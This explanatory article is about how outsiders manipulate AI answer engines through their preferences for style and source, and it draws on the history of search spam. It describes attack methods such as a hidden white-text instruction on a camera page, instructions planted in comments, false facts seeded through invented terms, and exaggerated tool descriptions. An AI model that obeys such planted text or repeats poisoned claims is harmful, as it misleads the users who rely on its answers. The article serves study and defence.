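# How Outsiders Manipulate AI Assistants' Answers Through the Models' Preferences for Style and Source

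## How an outsider's text reaches an assistant's answer

An answer engine is an AI system that finds documents and writes one answer from them, usually with citations. Examples include ChatGPT with web search, Perplexity and the AI Overviews on Google's results pages. Most of the documents come from third parties, meaning people and companies who neither use nor provide the system. Language models favour some wordings, layouts and kinds of publisher over others, and a third party who knows these preferences can write to suit them. Website owners have long practised search engine optimization (SEO), changing pages or links so that a site ranks higher in a search engine. The newer practice of generative engine optimization (GEO) involves changing content so that answer engines cite, use or recommend it more.

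Suppose someone asks ChatGPT which home blood-pressure monitor to buy. A company that makes monitors has some influence over most of the steps between the question and the answer, but it doesn't fully control any of them.

### From the question to the citation

The assistant may not search the web at all. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a search can start automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and users can also start one manually. Without a search, the model answers from its training data, so nothing an outsider published last week can affect the answer. An outsider can influence whether a search happens only through the user. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) describes a disinformer who spreads an invented term so that people later type it into their prompts. A term absent from the model's training data is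 a good reason to search.

When an assistant does search the web, it rarely uses the user's exact words. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, ran 80 questions 20 times each with GPT-5.5 Instant and read the event stream that the ChatGPT website sends to the browser. No search query in these 1,600 runs matched the question as typed, and about 70% of the runs on Chinese questions searched only in English. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, replayed 651 questions about US home internet through OpenAI's programming interface (API). The model wrote about four keyword-style queries per question. It added the current year to 23% of them and a brand the user had not mentioned to 28%. Two runs on the same day had only 2.7% of their queries in common. Google calls this step "query fan-out" and gives the example of a question about a weedy lawn,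 which becomes separate searches for herbicides, removal without chemicals, and prevention.

So the monitor question might become "best upper arm blood pressure monitor 2026" plus a query about one brand's accuracy. ChatGPT may also draw on the user's rough location and saved memories, so two people who ask the same question can set off different searches. The maker sees none of this but can guess the rewritten queries. In *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) found query rewriting in eight of ten products. They then had a model predict likely rewrites and added these to test pages, which raised the pages' exposure on several engines.

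The maker's choices begin to matter at retrieval, the step that fetches candidate documents for a query. The maker must let the engine's crawler in, and for Google's AI features the page must also be in the search index and qualify to appear with a snippet. The maker writes the title and the paragraphs and can try to get other sites to write about the product, but it does not control the index or the ranking. A good position on Google is also a poor guide to what gets retrieved. In Chen and Koudas's replay, 97% of the pages that ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 for the same queries. Retrieval also depends heavily on chance. Of the candidates that Jiang and colleagues saw with GPT-5.5 Instant, 44.5% appeared in only one of the 20 runs of a question.

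An assistant does not cite a page that its search fails to return. Chen and Koudas checked 22,315 cited addresses, and ChatGPT's search had returned all of them. Their replay used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, through the API, and Jiang and colleagues found that API searches return less than a quarter of the pages that the ChatGPT website cites. The exact percentages may therefore differ for ordinary users, but the steps happen in the same order.

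Reranking then reorders the candidates and determines which ones the model reads. The selected candidates, the user's question and the provider's instructions make up the context, which is the text the model has before it when it writes the answer. In the replay, ChatGPT consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited 3. It cited 43.8% of the pages it ranked first and 3.5% of those at ranks 11 to 20. Position alone accounts for part of that gap. When Chen and Koudas showed the model the same eight sources in eight different orders, it cited a given source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's model showed no such effect.

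The maker can write a page that a reranker scores well, but it cannot control which other pages compete with it, and a gain at one stage may be lost at a later one. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) points to a production-style evaluation in which sending more queries retrieved more of the relevant documents, but reranking and the limit on context length could then wipe out the gain. The model may also receive only the snippet from the search results, in which case the rest of the page never reaches it.

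In the last step, the assistant writes the answer with its citations. It works from a single text that contains the maker's sentences, the user's question and whatever rivals have published. The maker controls its own passage, including any claims about other monitors, but cannot edit the question, the provider's instructions or the rivals' passages. Jiang and colleagues counted about 23 main candidates and 6.5 cited pages per run on the ChatGPT website with GPT-5.5 Instant. Their definition of a cited page is generous, since it includes supporting pages attached to a cited one.

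### Listings, tools and training data

Besides web pages, an outsider's text can reach an assistant through product feeds and business profiles. Google tells merchants that these can help their goods appear in AI responses. Sellers fill in the listings themselves, in a format the platform sets.

Outsiders can also influence an assistant's answer through the tools it calls. The model picks a tool by reading a description that the tool's developer wrote, so a flight-search company can advertise to the model in text meant to document its product. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) tested this with GPT-4 and Claude 3 in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*. They note that users often cannot see why the model selected a tool. The developer must first make the tool available to the assistant, for example by getting it into a store.

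Training data is the slowest route. Google states that its search models learn patterns from publicly accessible pages, and a model can later repeat what it learned about a brand without drawing on a page it retrieved. In 46% of the cases where ChatGPT named a brand that was not in the question, Chen and Koudas found no cited page that named it. What the model remembers also affects what it searches for. It included a brand in its searches in 67% of cases when it would have recommended that brand from memory, and in 11% otherwise. Chen and Koudas hypothesize that a company can change what a model remembers about it, deliberately and on schedule, but they did not test this.

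### Preferences and cues

A learned preference is a model's tendency, acquired in training, to favour texts with some feature when other things are equal. If ChatGPT recommends the monitor with the better accuracy data, it is answering the question rather than showing such a preference. To detect a preference, an experimenter has to keep the content the same and change only the feature.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models from six providers. The researchers wrote pairs of news stories with the same meaning, labelled them with different outlets, and asked the models which story met higher journalistic standards, controlling for the order of the two. Several models kept favouring particular outlets. An outlet's name is a source cue, a sign of where a text comes from, and so can be a domain, an author or a kind of site. *Source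 Preference in the Wild* (2026) reports a similar experiment, also with twelve models, which swapped the displayed sources of two items without changing their titles or content. The models chose the same item more often when it was shown with the favoured source.

A style cue is a feature of wording or layout, such as a confident tone, statistics, headings or length. In the replay, Chen and Koudas found that among pages at equal rank, ChatGPT was more likely to cite shorter pages and those with more headings. This correlation doesn't establish that style caused the citations, because better-organized sites may differ in other ways.

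Relying on such cues can be reasonable. In Khan and colleagues' tests, models chose a medical paper 96% of the time when it carried the label of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but the same label won only 19% of the time on computer vision papers. A label carries information, and human readers rely on labels too. The cue becomes a weakness when a third party can acquire it without the quality that normally goes with it. Anyone can add headings to a text, whereas getting a paper into a leading medical journal is very hard. Posting on an open forum that the engine happens to cite is often much closer in difficulty to adding headings.

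### Three methods that people confuse

Suppose the monitor has passed an independent accuracy test. The maker moves the result from a PDF to the top of its page, puts it under a heading that matches what buyers ask, and persuades a respected health site to report it. These changes exploit the model's preferences for certain styles and sources, even though every sentence may be true and the text contains no instructions to the model.

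In prompt injection, by contrast, a document contains text that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. Nestaas and colleagues built a web page for a fictional camera with one bland line of visible praise. The page also contained text, in white letters of font size 1, telling the model that this camera was the best one to buy and that it should mention no other. Such a page does not need to be persuasive, because the attack relies on the model mistaking data for a command.

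Planting false facts, or false-fact poisoning, needs no command either. The model uses the evidence as it should, but the evidence is false. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, made up a concept that did not yet appear on the web and described it in ordinary posts on public platforms. Within seven days, 8 of 10 AI search services had cited the posts. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* uses invented terms such as "Algorithmic Sanctuary Zones", supposedly places where sensors and tracking are switched off. If nobody else covers a topic, the false page has no competitors, so the model's preferences among sources hardly matter. A false claim about blood-pressure monitors, by contrast, would have to compete with thousands of other pages.

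The methods combine easily:

- **Preference and false fact.** The maker invents a trial with 400 patients and presents the result in a format that models favour. This is an information-distorting rewrite, an optimized version of a page that adds a false claim; an information-preserving rewrite keeps the facts as they were.
- **Preference and injection.** An attacker leaves a hidden instruction in a comment on a reputable site. The site's standing helps the text into the context, and the command does the rest. Chen and colleagues name comments on high-ranking sites as a risk of this kind.
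- **Injection and false fact.** A page claims that a rival monitor is under recall and instructs the model to open its answer with the warning.

Nestaas and colleagues introduced the term "preference manipulation attack" for text crafted to make a model choose the attacker's item over competing items. The term describes a goal, which any of the methods can serve. In their experiments with tools, mild praise in a description failed, but wildly exaggerated claims about the tool or its competitors succeeded without a direct instruction. A filter that strips out commands would have let those claims through. A fact-checker might catch them, but would find nothing wrong with the maker's true and well-placed test result. Whether anyone should object to that page is a question about rules for publishers, not detection.

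### Why a large gain can be a small one

Since a page earns a citation only after a search has run and retrieved it, the probability of a citation is a product. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of the GEO literature, gives the identity:

Pr(cited) = Pr(search runs) × Pr(retrieved, given search) × Pr(cited, given retrieved)

One published value for the first factor is 0.42. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, put questions from four Swiss consumer markets to ChatGPT up to ten times each, and 42.2% of the runs returned at least one citation. Martinez reads the other 57.8% as runs without a search. Schulte and colleagues counted citations, not searches, but the two are fairly closely related. Chen and Koudas replayed questions for which they had already collected answers. When the replay ran no search, 83% of the earlier answers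 to the same question had no citation, compared with 7% when it did search.

Liu and colleagues report a trigger rate of 98.3% for ChatGPT on a set of questions that asked for product comparisons, version-specific technical facts, recent news and collected opinions. This rate does not apply to other kinds of questions.

As an illustration, the maker's page might have a 0.10 chance of being retrieved and a 0.30 chance of being cited once retrieved. The 0.30 figure would fit a page that ranks fairly high in the engine's own list.

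| Case | Search runs | Retrieved | Cited | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original page | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.26% |
| Rewrite raises the last factor by 40% | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 1.76% |
| Retrieval doubles, page otherwise unchanged | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 2.52% |
| Rewrite raises the last factor by 40% but cuts retrieval by 30% | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 1.23% |

The original page is cited in about 1.3% of answers. A 40% relative gain in the last factor adds half a percentage point, or one more citation in roughly 200 answers. If the same rewrite makes the page harder to retrieve, the maker can end up slightly worse off. This happens when retrieval falls by more than about 29%.

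The 40% comes from the "up to 40%" that circulates in GEO marketing, which Martinez traces to a simulator in which five documents were already in the context. That setup fixes the first two factors at one, and the figure measured a page's share of the answer's text rather than its chance of being cited. The attacks by Nestaas and colleagues also assume that the attacker's text has already reached the model. A claim that a technique works 60% of the time is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which factors the test held fixed.

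Half a percentage point can still cause harm, because it comes to about 5,000 answers a month if users ask the question a million times. The estimate's accuracy also depends on all three factors describing the same questions, engine and period. Multiplying a Swiss search rate by a retrieval rate from American broadband questions would give a meaningless result. The identity also covers only citations. It doesn't count cases where an assistant names a monitor from memory or repeats a page's claims without linking to it.

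## What two decades of search spam teach

A search engine can't directly measure whether a page will help the searcher, so it ranks pages by a proxy, something that usually goes along with usefulness. Site owners then try to score well on the proxy itself, the search company fixes it, and spammers move on to whatever signal the engine relies on next. Answer engines retrieve from the same web, so most of what a maker of blood-pressure monitors might try on ChatGPT has a precedent in search. People in the trade call search engine optimization (SEO) "white hat" when it follows the engine's rules and "black hat" when it doesn't.

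### Words, links and reputation

Early search engines used ranking formulas that gave a page a higher score when it used the query's words more often, so publishers stuffed their pages with those words, sometimes in text the same colour as the background. Okapi BM25, a formula still used as a standard baseline, limits the gain by making each repetition add less than the one before. Engines also added spam classifiers and measures of page quality. They lost some evidence of relevance as a result, since a page that repeats a term because it covers the subject thoroughly can look like a stuffed one. Light stuffing also remained hard for classifiers to detect because, as Kurland and Tennenholtz point out in *Competitive Search* (2022), it need not harm a page or turn it into spam.

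Links were harder to fake than words, at least at first. PageRank, which Sergey Brin and Larry Page published in 1998, scores a page by the links that point to it and weights each link by the score of the page it comes from. For a web of N pages:

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

The sum runs over the pages q that link to p, L(q) is the number of links on q, and d is usually 0.85. The term (1 − d)/N gives every page a small score even if nothing links to it, and a link farm collects those small scores in one place. Suppose the monitor maker sets up 1,000 empty pages that link only to its product page, the product page links back to all of them, and nobody else links to any of these pages. The product page's score is then (1 + 1,000d)/((1 + d)N), which is 460 times the average page's score when d is 0.85.

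In 2004 researchers at Stanford and Yahoo proposed TrustRank, which keeps PageRank's formula but gives a starting score only to a small set of sites that a person has checked. A link farm then scores zero if no chain of links leads to it from those sites. However, the method requires manual checking, and an honest new site also scores zero until links from the trusted sites lead to it. Spammers now needed links from respectable sites, so they began to buy them or plant them in blog comments and on hacked pages.

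In April 2012, Google responded to paid links with the Penguin update, which demoted sites with unnatural link patterns and affected about 3% of English queries. But this meant a competitor could hurt a site's ranking by buying spam links to it. Google introduced a tool for disavowing links that October, and since 2016 Penguin has mostly ignored spam links instead of demoting the site they point to.

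Content farms ranked well without keyword stuffing or bought links. Sites such as eHow generated articles from popular searches, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Google changes search formula to push down ‘low-quality’ sites* (2011). eHow's owner, Demand Media, produced thousands of articles a day, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Google demotes ‘low-quality’ websites in search overhaul* (2011). The articles matched the queries well but were often nearly worthless. Google responded in February 2011 with its Panda update. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) describes the targets as sites that add little value for users or copy from other sites, and reports that the update affected 11.8% of queries.

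In April 2011, Google extended Panda to English-language users worldwide and, in some high-confidence cases, began to use data on which sites people had blocked (Google, 2011). The additions affected about 2% of US queries. When Panda reached other languages that August, it noticeably changed the results for 6 to 9% of queries in most of them, according to Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011). Panda judged sites as well as pages, which hurt good pages on mixed sites. Google warned owners that poor material in one part of a site could lower the rankings of the rest. Judging whole sites also made a site's overall standing more valuable, which gave spammers a reason to publish on well-regarded sites.

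Cloaking corrupts what the engine measures, whichever proxy it uses. The server recognizes the engine's crawler and sends it an optimized page, but sends human visitors a different one. An engine can catch this by fetching the page twice, once as a crawler and once as an ordinary browser, and comparing the copies. This doubles the fetching and raises false alarms, because many legitimate pages change between visits. Chen and colleagues built such a detector for their tests of answer engines, and a manual check of 100 pages it had flagged found that 13 were not cloaked.

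That leaves reputation, which a spammer can get by buying an expired domain that still has good links, exploiting a faulty redirect on a university site, or paying a magazine to host product reviews. The practice had a name in the business press by January 2024, when *It's the worst quality results on Google I've seen* (Confino, 2024) reported a search executive's complaints about "SEO parasites". Google banned the abuse of expired domains and of other sites' reputations that March, and in 2026 it issued rules on AI answers too. Enforcement is hard because a newspaper's genuine product tests and a rented review section can look much the same from outside.

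### Why the most relevant ranking can be a bad one

Search engine designers long treated the web as a fixed collection of pages. In *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017) studied what happens when publishers rewrite their pages in response to the ranking. They examined the probability ranking principle, which orders pages by their probability of being relevant. This order is the best possible if the collection is fixed, all users value results alike, and one page's relevance doesn't depend on another's.

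In their model, two publishers each write one page and users read only the top result. A publisher earns 1 for each query on which it comes first, and a coin flip settles ties. Suppose two thirds of the queries are about the accuracy of monitors and one third are about cuff sizes. If both publishers write about accuracy, each earns 1/3. Switching to cuff sizes would also earn 1/3, so neither has a reason to switch, and the third of users who ask about cuff sizes find nothing. The total benefit to users is 2/3 instead of a possible 1. The price of anarchy is the ratio between the best possible total and the total in the worst stable state, which here is 1.5. As long as a page can cover only one topic, no ranking rule does better with this mix of queries.

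A page that covers both topics changes the result. Suppose such a page is worth 0.9 to a reader of either topic, since the reader has to find the relevant part. Ranking by relevance always puts it below a page devoted to accuracy, so it ranks first only for the cuff-size queries. Ben Basat and colleagues propose a partly random rule instead, which, with these numbers, puts the mixed page first for about 29% of the accuracy queries.

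| What the two publishers write | Earnings, ranking by relevance | Earnings, partly random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Both on accuracy | 0.33 and 0.33 | 0.33 and 0.33 |
| One on accuracy, one on both topics | 0.67 and 0.30 | 0.47 and 0.47 |

A publisher who adds cuff sizes loses a little under relevance ranking but gains under the random rule, which keeps the users' total at or above 0.91 in every stable state. However, some people with a question about accuracy then see the second-best page first. Randomizing also helps when writers differ in skill. Relevance ranking can then have a price of anarchy of up to 2, while flipping a coin between two publishers' pages of similar quality keeps it below 1.69.

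The model assumes that the search engine knows each page's true relevance and that a publisher earns exactly what readers gain. Spam breaks the second assumption, so the result doesn't directly apply to it. I think the result is more uncomfortable than one about spam, though, because it means that honest publishers competing for rank in a well-designed search engine can remove useful material from the web.

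Experiments also provide some evidence for this. *Information retrieval meets game theory* (Raifer, Raiber and colleagues, 2017) describes contests in which students rewrote short texts to climb a ranking whose formula was undisclosed, and the texts became less diverse. Kurland and Tennenholtz explain that the students copied whatever had ranked highly, because past rankings were their only clue to how it worked. They warn that a false claim in a top-ranked page could spread in the same way.

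The competition may also never settle. *The Search for Stability* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2023) models publishers who start from a page they like and are penalized for moving away from it. Suppose two publishers start with the same page, and the page closest to the query gets all the traffic. Each can overtake the other with a small edit, until the penalty for further editing exceeds the value of the traffic. One then returns to the original text, the winner can move back toward it too, and the race starts again.

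*Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to answer engines. It treats an answer as a weighted average of the retrieved pages and the language model's prior knowledge, and publishers earn credit for being close to that answer. Editing a retrieved page therefore also changes the answer that other publishers are trying to match. If the closest page gets all the credit, some versions of the game have no stable state. Sharing credit smoothly by closeness usually led to a stable state in simulations, but the paper guarantees stability only for a narrow family of linear rules. Stable rules sometimes left publishers and users worse off overall than unstable ones.

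Language models have made it easier to adapt texts to search rankings. In *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models*, Bardas, Mordo and colleagues (2025) entered GPT-4o in ranking contests against students who didn't know they were facing a bot. GPT-4o was given past rankings but not the ranking formula. With the better of two prompts, it gained 9.8% of the largest possible climb in rank per round, against 2.9% for the students, and annotators judged its texts relevant more often. *RLRF* (2025) reports that models trained on a ranker's feedback consistently beat models that only receive a prompt.

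### A year of product reviews

*Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) provides the best recent measurement of the contest on live search engines. They collected the top 20 results for 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. They did this in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. For comparison, they ran the same queries on a research engine that uses plain BM25 over 200 million popular pages.

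Affiliate links, which pay a site a commission when a reader buys, appeared on 29% of the results from Startpage, 42% of those from Bing and 18% of those from the research engine, but on only 2.35% of the pages in the underlying collection. Much of the difference between the results and the collection can be explained without spam, because the queries ask for reviews and reviews often carry affiliate links. The gap between the commercial engines and the research engine is better evidence of spam, although a weaker engine would also find fewer reviews.

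Higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links on average. The correlation between rank and the average number of links at each rank was −0.99 (negative because rank 1 is the top), but the number of links on a single page predicts very little about its position. Bevendorff and colleagues also take repetitive vocabulary as a sign of low quality. That inference is weaker, because longer texts repeat words more and the higher-ranked pages were longer.

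Google's updates worked for a while. The August and September 2022 updates removed several spam sites entirely, but affiliate pages gradually returned between updates. Bing started from a high level and cut the number of affiliate links on its most link-heavy pages by almost 70% between February and August 2023. Google's results improved somewhat on this measure over the year, so the answer to the question in the paper's title is closer to "no" than the paper's reputation suggests.

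Magazines with a secondary review section were the type of site that most often entered Google's top 30 for the first time. Some outright spam sites, such as socialmoms.com, had probably changed owners or been hijacked. Both fit the older pattern of using an existing reputation because building a new one takes too long.

### Do the old tricks work on answer engines?

Chen and colleagues tested this in March 2026 with SEO-Bench, a set of 1,000 black-hat pages, each paired with a query for which it had reached Google's top 50. There are 200 pages for each of five techniques: keyword stuffing, link farms, cloaking, redirection from trusted sites, and "semantic confusion", which hides an illicit promotion in copied legitimate text. They ran each query three times on each of nine answer engines.

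An engine could block a page in three phases. It could run no search (understanding), search without finding the page (retrieval), or find the page and leave it out of the references (summarizing). The average blocking rates were 15.7%, 98.2% and 85.2%, each counted only among the attacks that had reached that phase. The share that gets through all of them is therefore:

(1 − 0.157) × (1 − 0.982) × (1 − 0.852) = 0.843 × 0.018 × 0.148 ≈ 0.0022

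About 0.22% of attacks succeed, which gives the paper's headline of 99.78% blocked. ChatGPT and Gemini don't reveal what they retrieve, so their summarizing rates also cover retrieval and the averages mix slightly different measures. This has little effect on the total, since multiplying the rates within each engine before averaging gives about 99.7% blocked. The spread between engines is more interesting, ranging from no successful attacks on ChatGPT to about 1.6% on Komo, a small commercial engine.

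ChatGPT's perfect score is due in large part to not searching. It ran no search for 75.8% of the queries, and in most of those cases it mistook the query for a statement. This failure to understand bare keywords does not protect users who type a proper question.

A larger problem with the retrieval figure is that it counts a page as blocked even if the page was never in the engine's index. Chen and colleagues chose pages that ranked on Google for one exact query, then looked for them on engines that rewrite the query and often use another index. Honest pages would go missing too, and the study has no control group to show how often. Chen and Koudas's replay, with about 26 pages per question and a 3% overlap with Google's top 50, gives a rough idea. At that rate, fewer than one of Google's 50 results would turn up, and about 98% of ordinary pages would count as "blocked". The engines and questions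 differ, so the close match with 98.2% is partly luck, but the retrieval figure can't be read as a measure of spam filtering.

A side experiment partly separates the two causes. Chen and colleagues sent the rewritten queries back to Google, so the index stayed the same, and 98.16% failed to bring up the original page. Even tiny wording changes cut the success rate below 10%. Rewriting alone can therefore account for most of the blocking, at least until an attacker learns to predict the rewrites.

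The last phase did little to keep out spam on the two smaller commercial engines, Perplexity and Komo, which cited about a third of the black-hat pages they retrieved. The percentages are consistent with Perplexity citing 6 of 17 such pages and Komo citing 16 of 49.

The tests also used old models, gpt-4o-mini and gemini-1.5, which are generations behind what people use now. Newer models may judge pages better, but if they search more often, they also lose the accidental protection of not searching.

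Semantic confusion was the most effective technique. Keyword stuffing failed on every engine, as it had in the early GEO tests, and redirection and link farms almost never succeeded. The engines' preference for established domains helps defend against such spam, but it also makes a compromised page on a well-known site more valuable to attackers.

### Seven new strategies

Chen and colleagues then designed attacks for answer engines. They put up 450 small sites under a domain they controlled, each promoting a different brand of the same product. The sites came in nine versions, with 50 sites per version. One version was plain, one used semantic confusion, and the rest each used one of the new strategies. The researchers ran their prompt ten times on each engine, telling it to search only within that domain. This restriction kept the test pages out of other people's answers, but it also made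 the pages compete only with one another, not with established review sites.

The table shows each version's share of the test pages that an engine retrieved. If the engine had no preference, each version would get about 11%.

| Version | Change to the page | Perplexity | Komo | Khoj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain page | None | 7.3% | 8.3% | 12.4% |
| Semantic confusion | Promotion inserted into a news story | 0% | 0% | 3.5% |
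| Rewritten-query stuffing | Predicted rewrites of the query added | 19.8% | 24.0% | 16.3% |
| Internal links | The 50 sites link to each other | 10.4% | 10.4% | 5.0% |
| Multimodal resources | Twice as many images | 8.3% | 9.4% | 6.9% |
| Nested structure | An extra level of subheadings | 6.3% | 1.0% | 26.7% |
| Segmented text | Paragraphs half as long | 28.1% | 30.2% | 17.3% |
| Relevance enhancement | Off-topic parts cut, product details added | 11.5% | 10.4% | 4.5% |
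| Question-and-answer format | A question before each paragraph | 8.3% | 6.3% | 7.4% |

Segmented text and rewritten-query stuffing stand out among the strategies. According to the paper's summary, they double the manipulation rate. Segmented pages got at least twice the plain page's share of retrievals on five of the seven engines that produced results, and pages stuffed with rewritten queries did so on four. But on two open-source engines, one of the strategies backfired: segmented pages did worse than plain ones on Storm, and stuffed pages did worse than plain ones on Perplexica. Khoj favored the extra subheadings. ChatGPT and Gemini are missing from the results because their models refused to open any of the test sites.

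These are shares of the successes, so they don't show how often an attack succeeds. The citation shares also rest on small numbers. Perplexity's are all multiples of one eighth, which fits a total of eight citations, including three for segmented text and two for query stuffing but none for the plain page. The retrieval counts are larger and more reliable.

Rewritten-query stuffing is keyword stuffing that uses words from the engine's own likely queries. The older version failed on all nine engines because it repeated trending words that had little to do with the page or with what the engine searched for.

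## Finding which wording and formats sway a model

Shorter paragraphs and predicted queries helped test pages get through retrieval, where an engine mainly matches text to a query. A language model then reads the retrieved pages, and preferences it acquired in training can affect how it uses them. Most published evidence on these preferences comes from a related task, in which models grade answers rather than look for information. So a maker of blood-pressure monitors who hears that models favour bullet points can't assume that ChatGPT will rely on a page full of them.

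### Where a preference for a style comes from

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, where style correlates with content. Numbered references, for instance, appear mostly in scholarly writing, so a model could learn to treat a reference list as a sign of reliability even if its developers didn't intend it. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because someone would have to retrain a large model on text without that correlation.

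Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Wataoka and colleagues found in 2024 that models gave higher grades to answers with low perplexity, whoever had written them, according to *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026). Models tend to write text with low perplexity. In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 rewrote 1,000 passages from a question-answering dataset. The average perplexity was 36 for the human originals, 25 for GPT-3.5's versions and 19 for LLaMA-2's.

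Developers then train the model further on human preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer a single score that predicts the raters' choices. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives the usual formula, which dates from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry:

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

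Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a larger gap gives a more confident prediction.

Suppose raters compare many pairs of equally good answers that differ only in length, and they choose the longer one 60% of the time. The reward model fits these choices best when it scores the longer answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so it rewards length. Suppose also that, when two answers are equally long, raters choose the one with the clearer explanation 55% of the time. Clarity then raises the score by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If the reward model adds the two effects, a longer, less clear answer scores about 0.20 higher than a shorter, clearer one.

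The developers use these scores to train the assistant. Raters chose the longer answer in only 60% of the pairs, but the longer answer scored higher in every pair, so training rewards the assistant for always writing at length.

Real reward models are more complicated than this example. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), part of the link between length and reward reflects useful content, and without any correction the link flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). The example also concerns the assistant's own answers, so it doesn't show that the assistant will favour long pages by other people. Research on reward models usually doesn't examine that question.

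### What models favour when they grade answers

Developers also use ordinary language models as judges by asking them which of two answers is better. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, tested 18 judges and reward models on answer pairs that people had already ranked. For each feature, such as length, they had a model rewrite the worse answer to add the feature and the better answer to reduce it. They then measured what percentage of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong. The table shows the results for four judges and one reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2 (the version built on Llama 3.1).

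| Feature added to the worse answer | GPT-3.5 Turbo | o4-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 66.0 | 30.5 | 22.5 | 11.2 | 15.5 |
| Invented citations | 28.2 | 5.6 | 10.6 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Attractive formatting | 41.1 | 13.7 | 17.6 | 22.1 | 20.4 |
| Confident tone | 35.3 | 10.3 | 11.6 | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Specific-looking details | 45.5 | 5.6 | 10.0 | 1.7 | 7.9 |

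GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, is included for historical context. Scholarly-looking citations often swayed it but have little effect on the stronger judges, though length and formatting still sway them. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both people and models.

Some of these reversals are noise. Across all twelve biases that Zhou and colleagues tested, GPT-3.5 changed 1,087 verdicts from right to wrong and only 118 from wrong to right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points, compared with more than 21 for GPT-3.5. On the other hand, the researchers discarded rewritten pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer agreed with the human ranking. This filter removes pairs where the rewriting changed which answer was actually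 better, but probably also some of the pairs most likely to fool a strong judge.

Length can also count against an answer. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models correct answers to school maths problems in a short version of about 170 words and a wordy one of about 480. An older reward model preferred the wordy answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, scored wordy answers lower and sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over a long correct one. Skywork-Reward-V2 was among the models that overcorrected, although longer answers still led it to the wrong choice in some of Zhou and colleagues' general-purpose pairs. The rule that "models reward length" is therefore out of date, and a maker who followed it might get lower scores.

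The results on confidence are more consistent. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of answers. All five reward models preferred a plainly stated wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

Human raters may not be the direct cause. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites an experiment in which model judges penalized expressions of uncertainty and people did not. Hedged answers in the training data may have been wrong more often, so a reward model could learn to mark down hedging even if no rater disliked it. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

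### The preference for model-written text

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) ran experiments that come closer to what a shopping assistant does. They asked five models to recommend one of two items, which were really the same item described once by a person and once by a model. For the 109 products, the model that wrote the descriptions worked from a list of features taken from the human advertisement, which kept the facts similar.

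| Item | Models choosing GPT-4's text | People choosing GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The human figures come from only six research assistants per category, so the smaller gaps for papers and films are uncertain. The film test is also weaker because the models wrote plot summaries from the title and year alone and may have described different events. When GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries, models and people chose them about equally often. The gap for products is so wide that a larger panel would probably shrink it rather than remove it. But the experiment changed the whole text at once, so it can't show which features of model prose the models responded to.

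The monitor maker would need a different text for each engine if each model preferred its own prose, rather than model prose in general. Żatuchin reanalysed 21,828 of Laurito and colleagues' trials, comparing how often models chose their own text with the rate expected from each writer's general appeal and each chooser's general leaning. Models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The design had a 97% chance of detecting an effect of 5 points.

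Żatuchin sells measurements of how AI engines describe brands and so has an interest in the question, but anyone can check the calculation against the public data. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. The newer results Żatuchin cites also don't show a general preference for a model's own text. One group tested 20 judges on answers of equal quality, and eight favoured their own answers while nine marked them down. Another group derived rules for what Gemini, GPT and Claude prefer in web pages, and found that the three shared 79% to 84% of the rules, so a maker can probably write one text for all the engines.

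### How to isolate one feature

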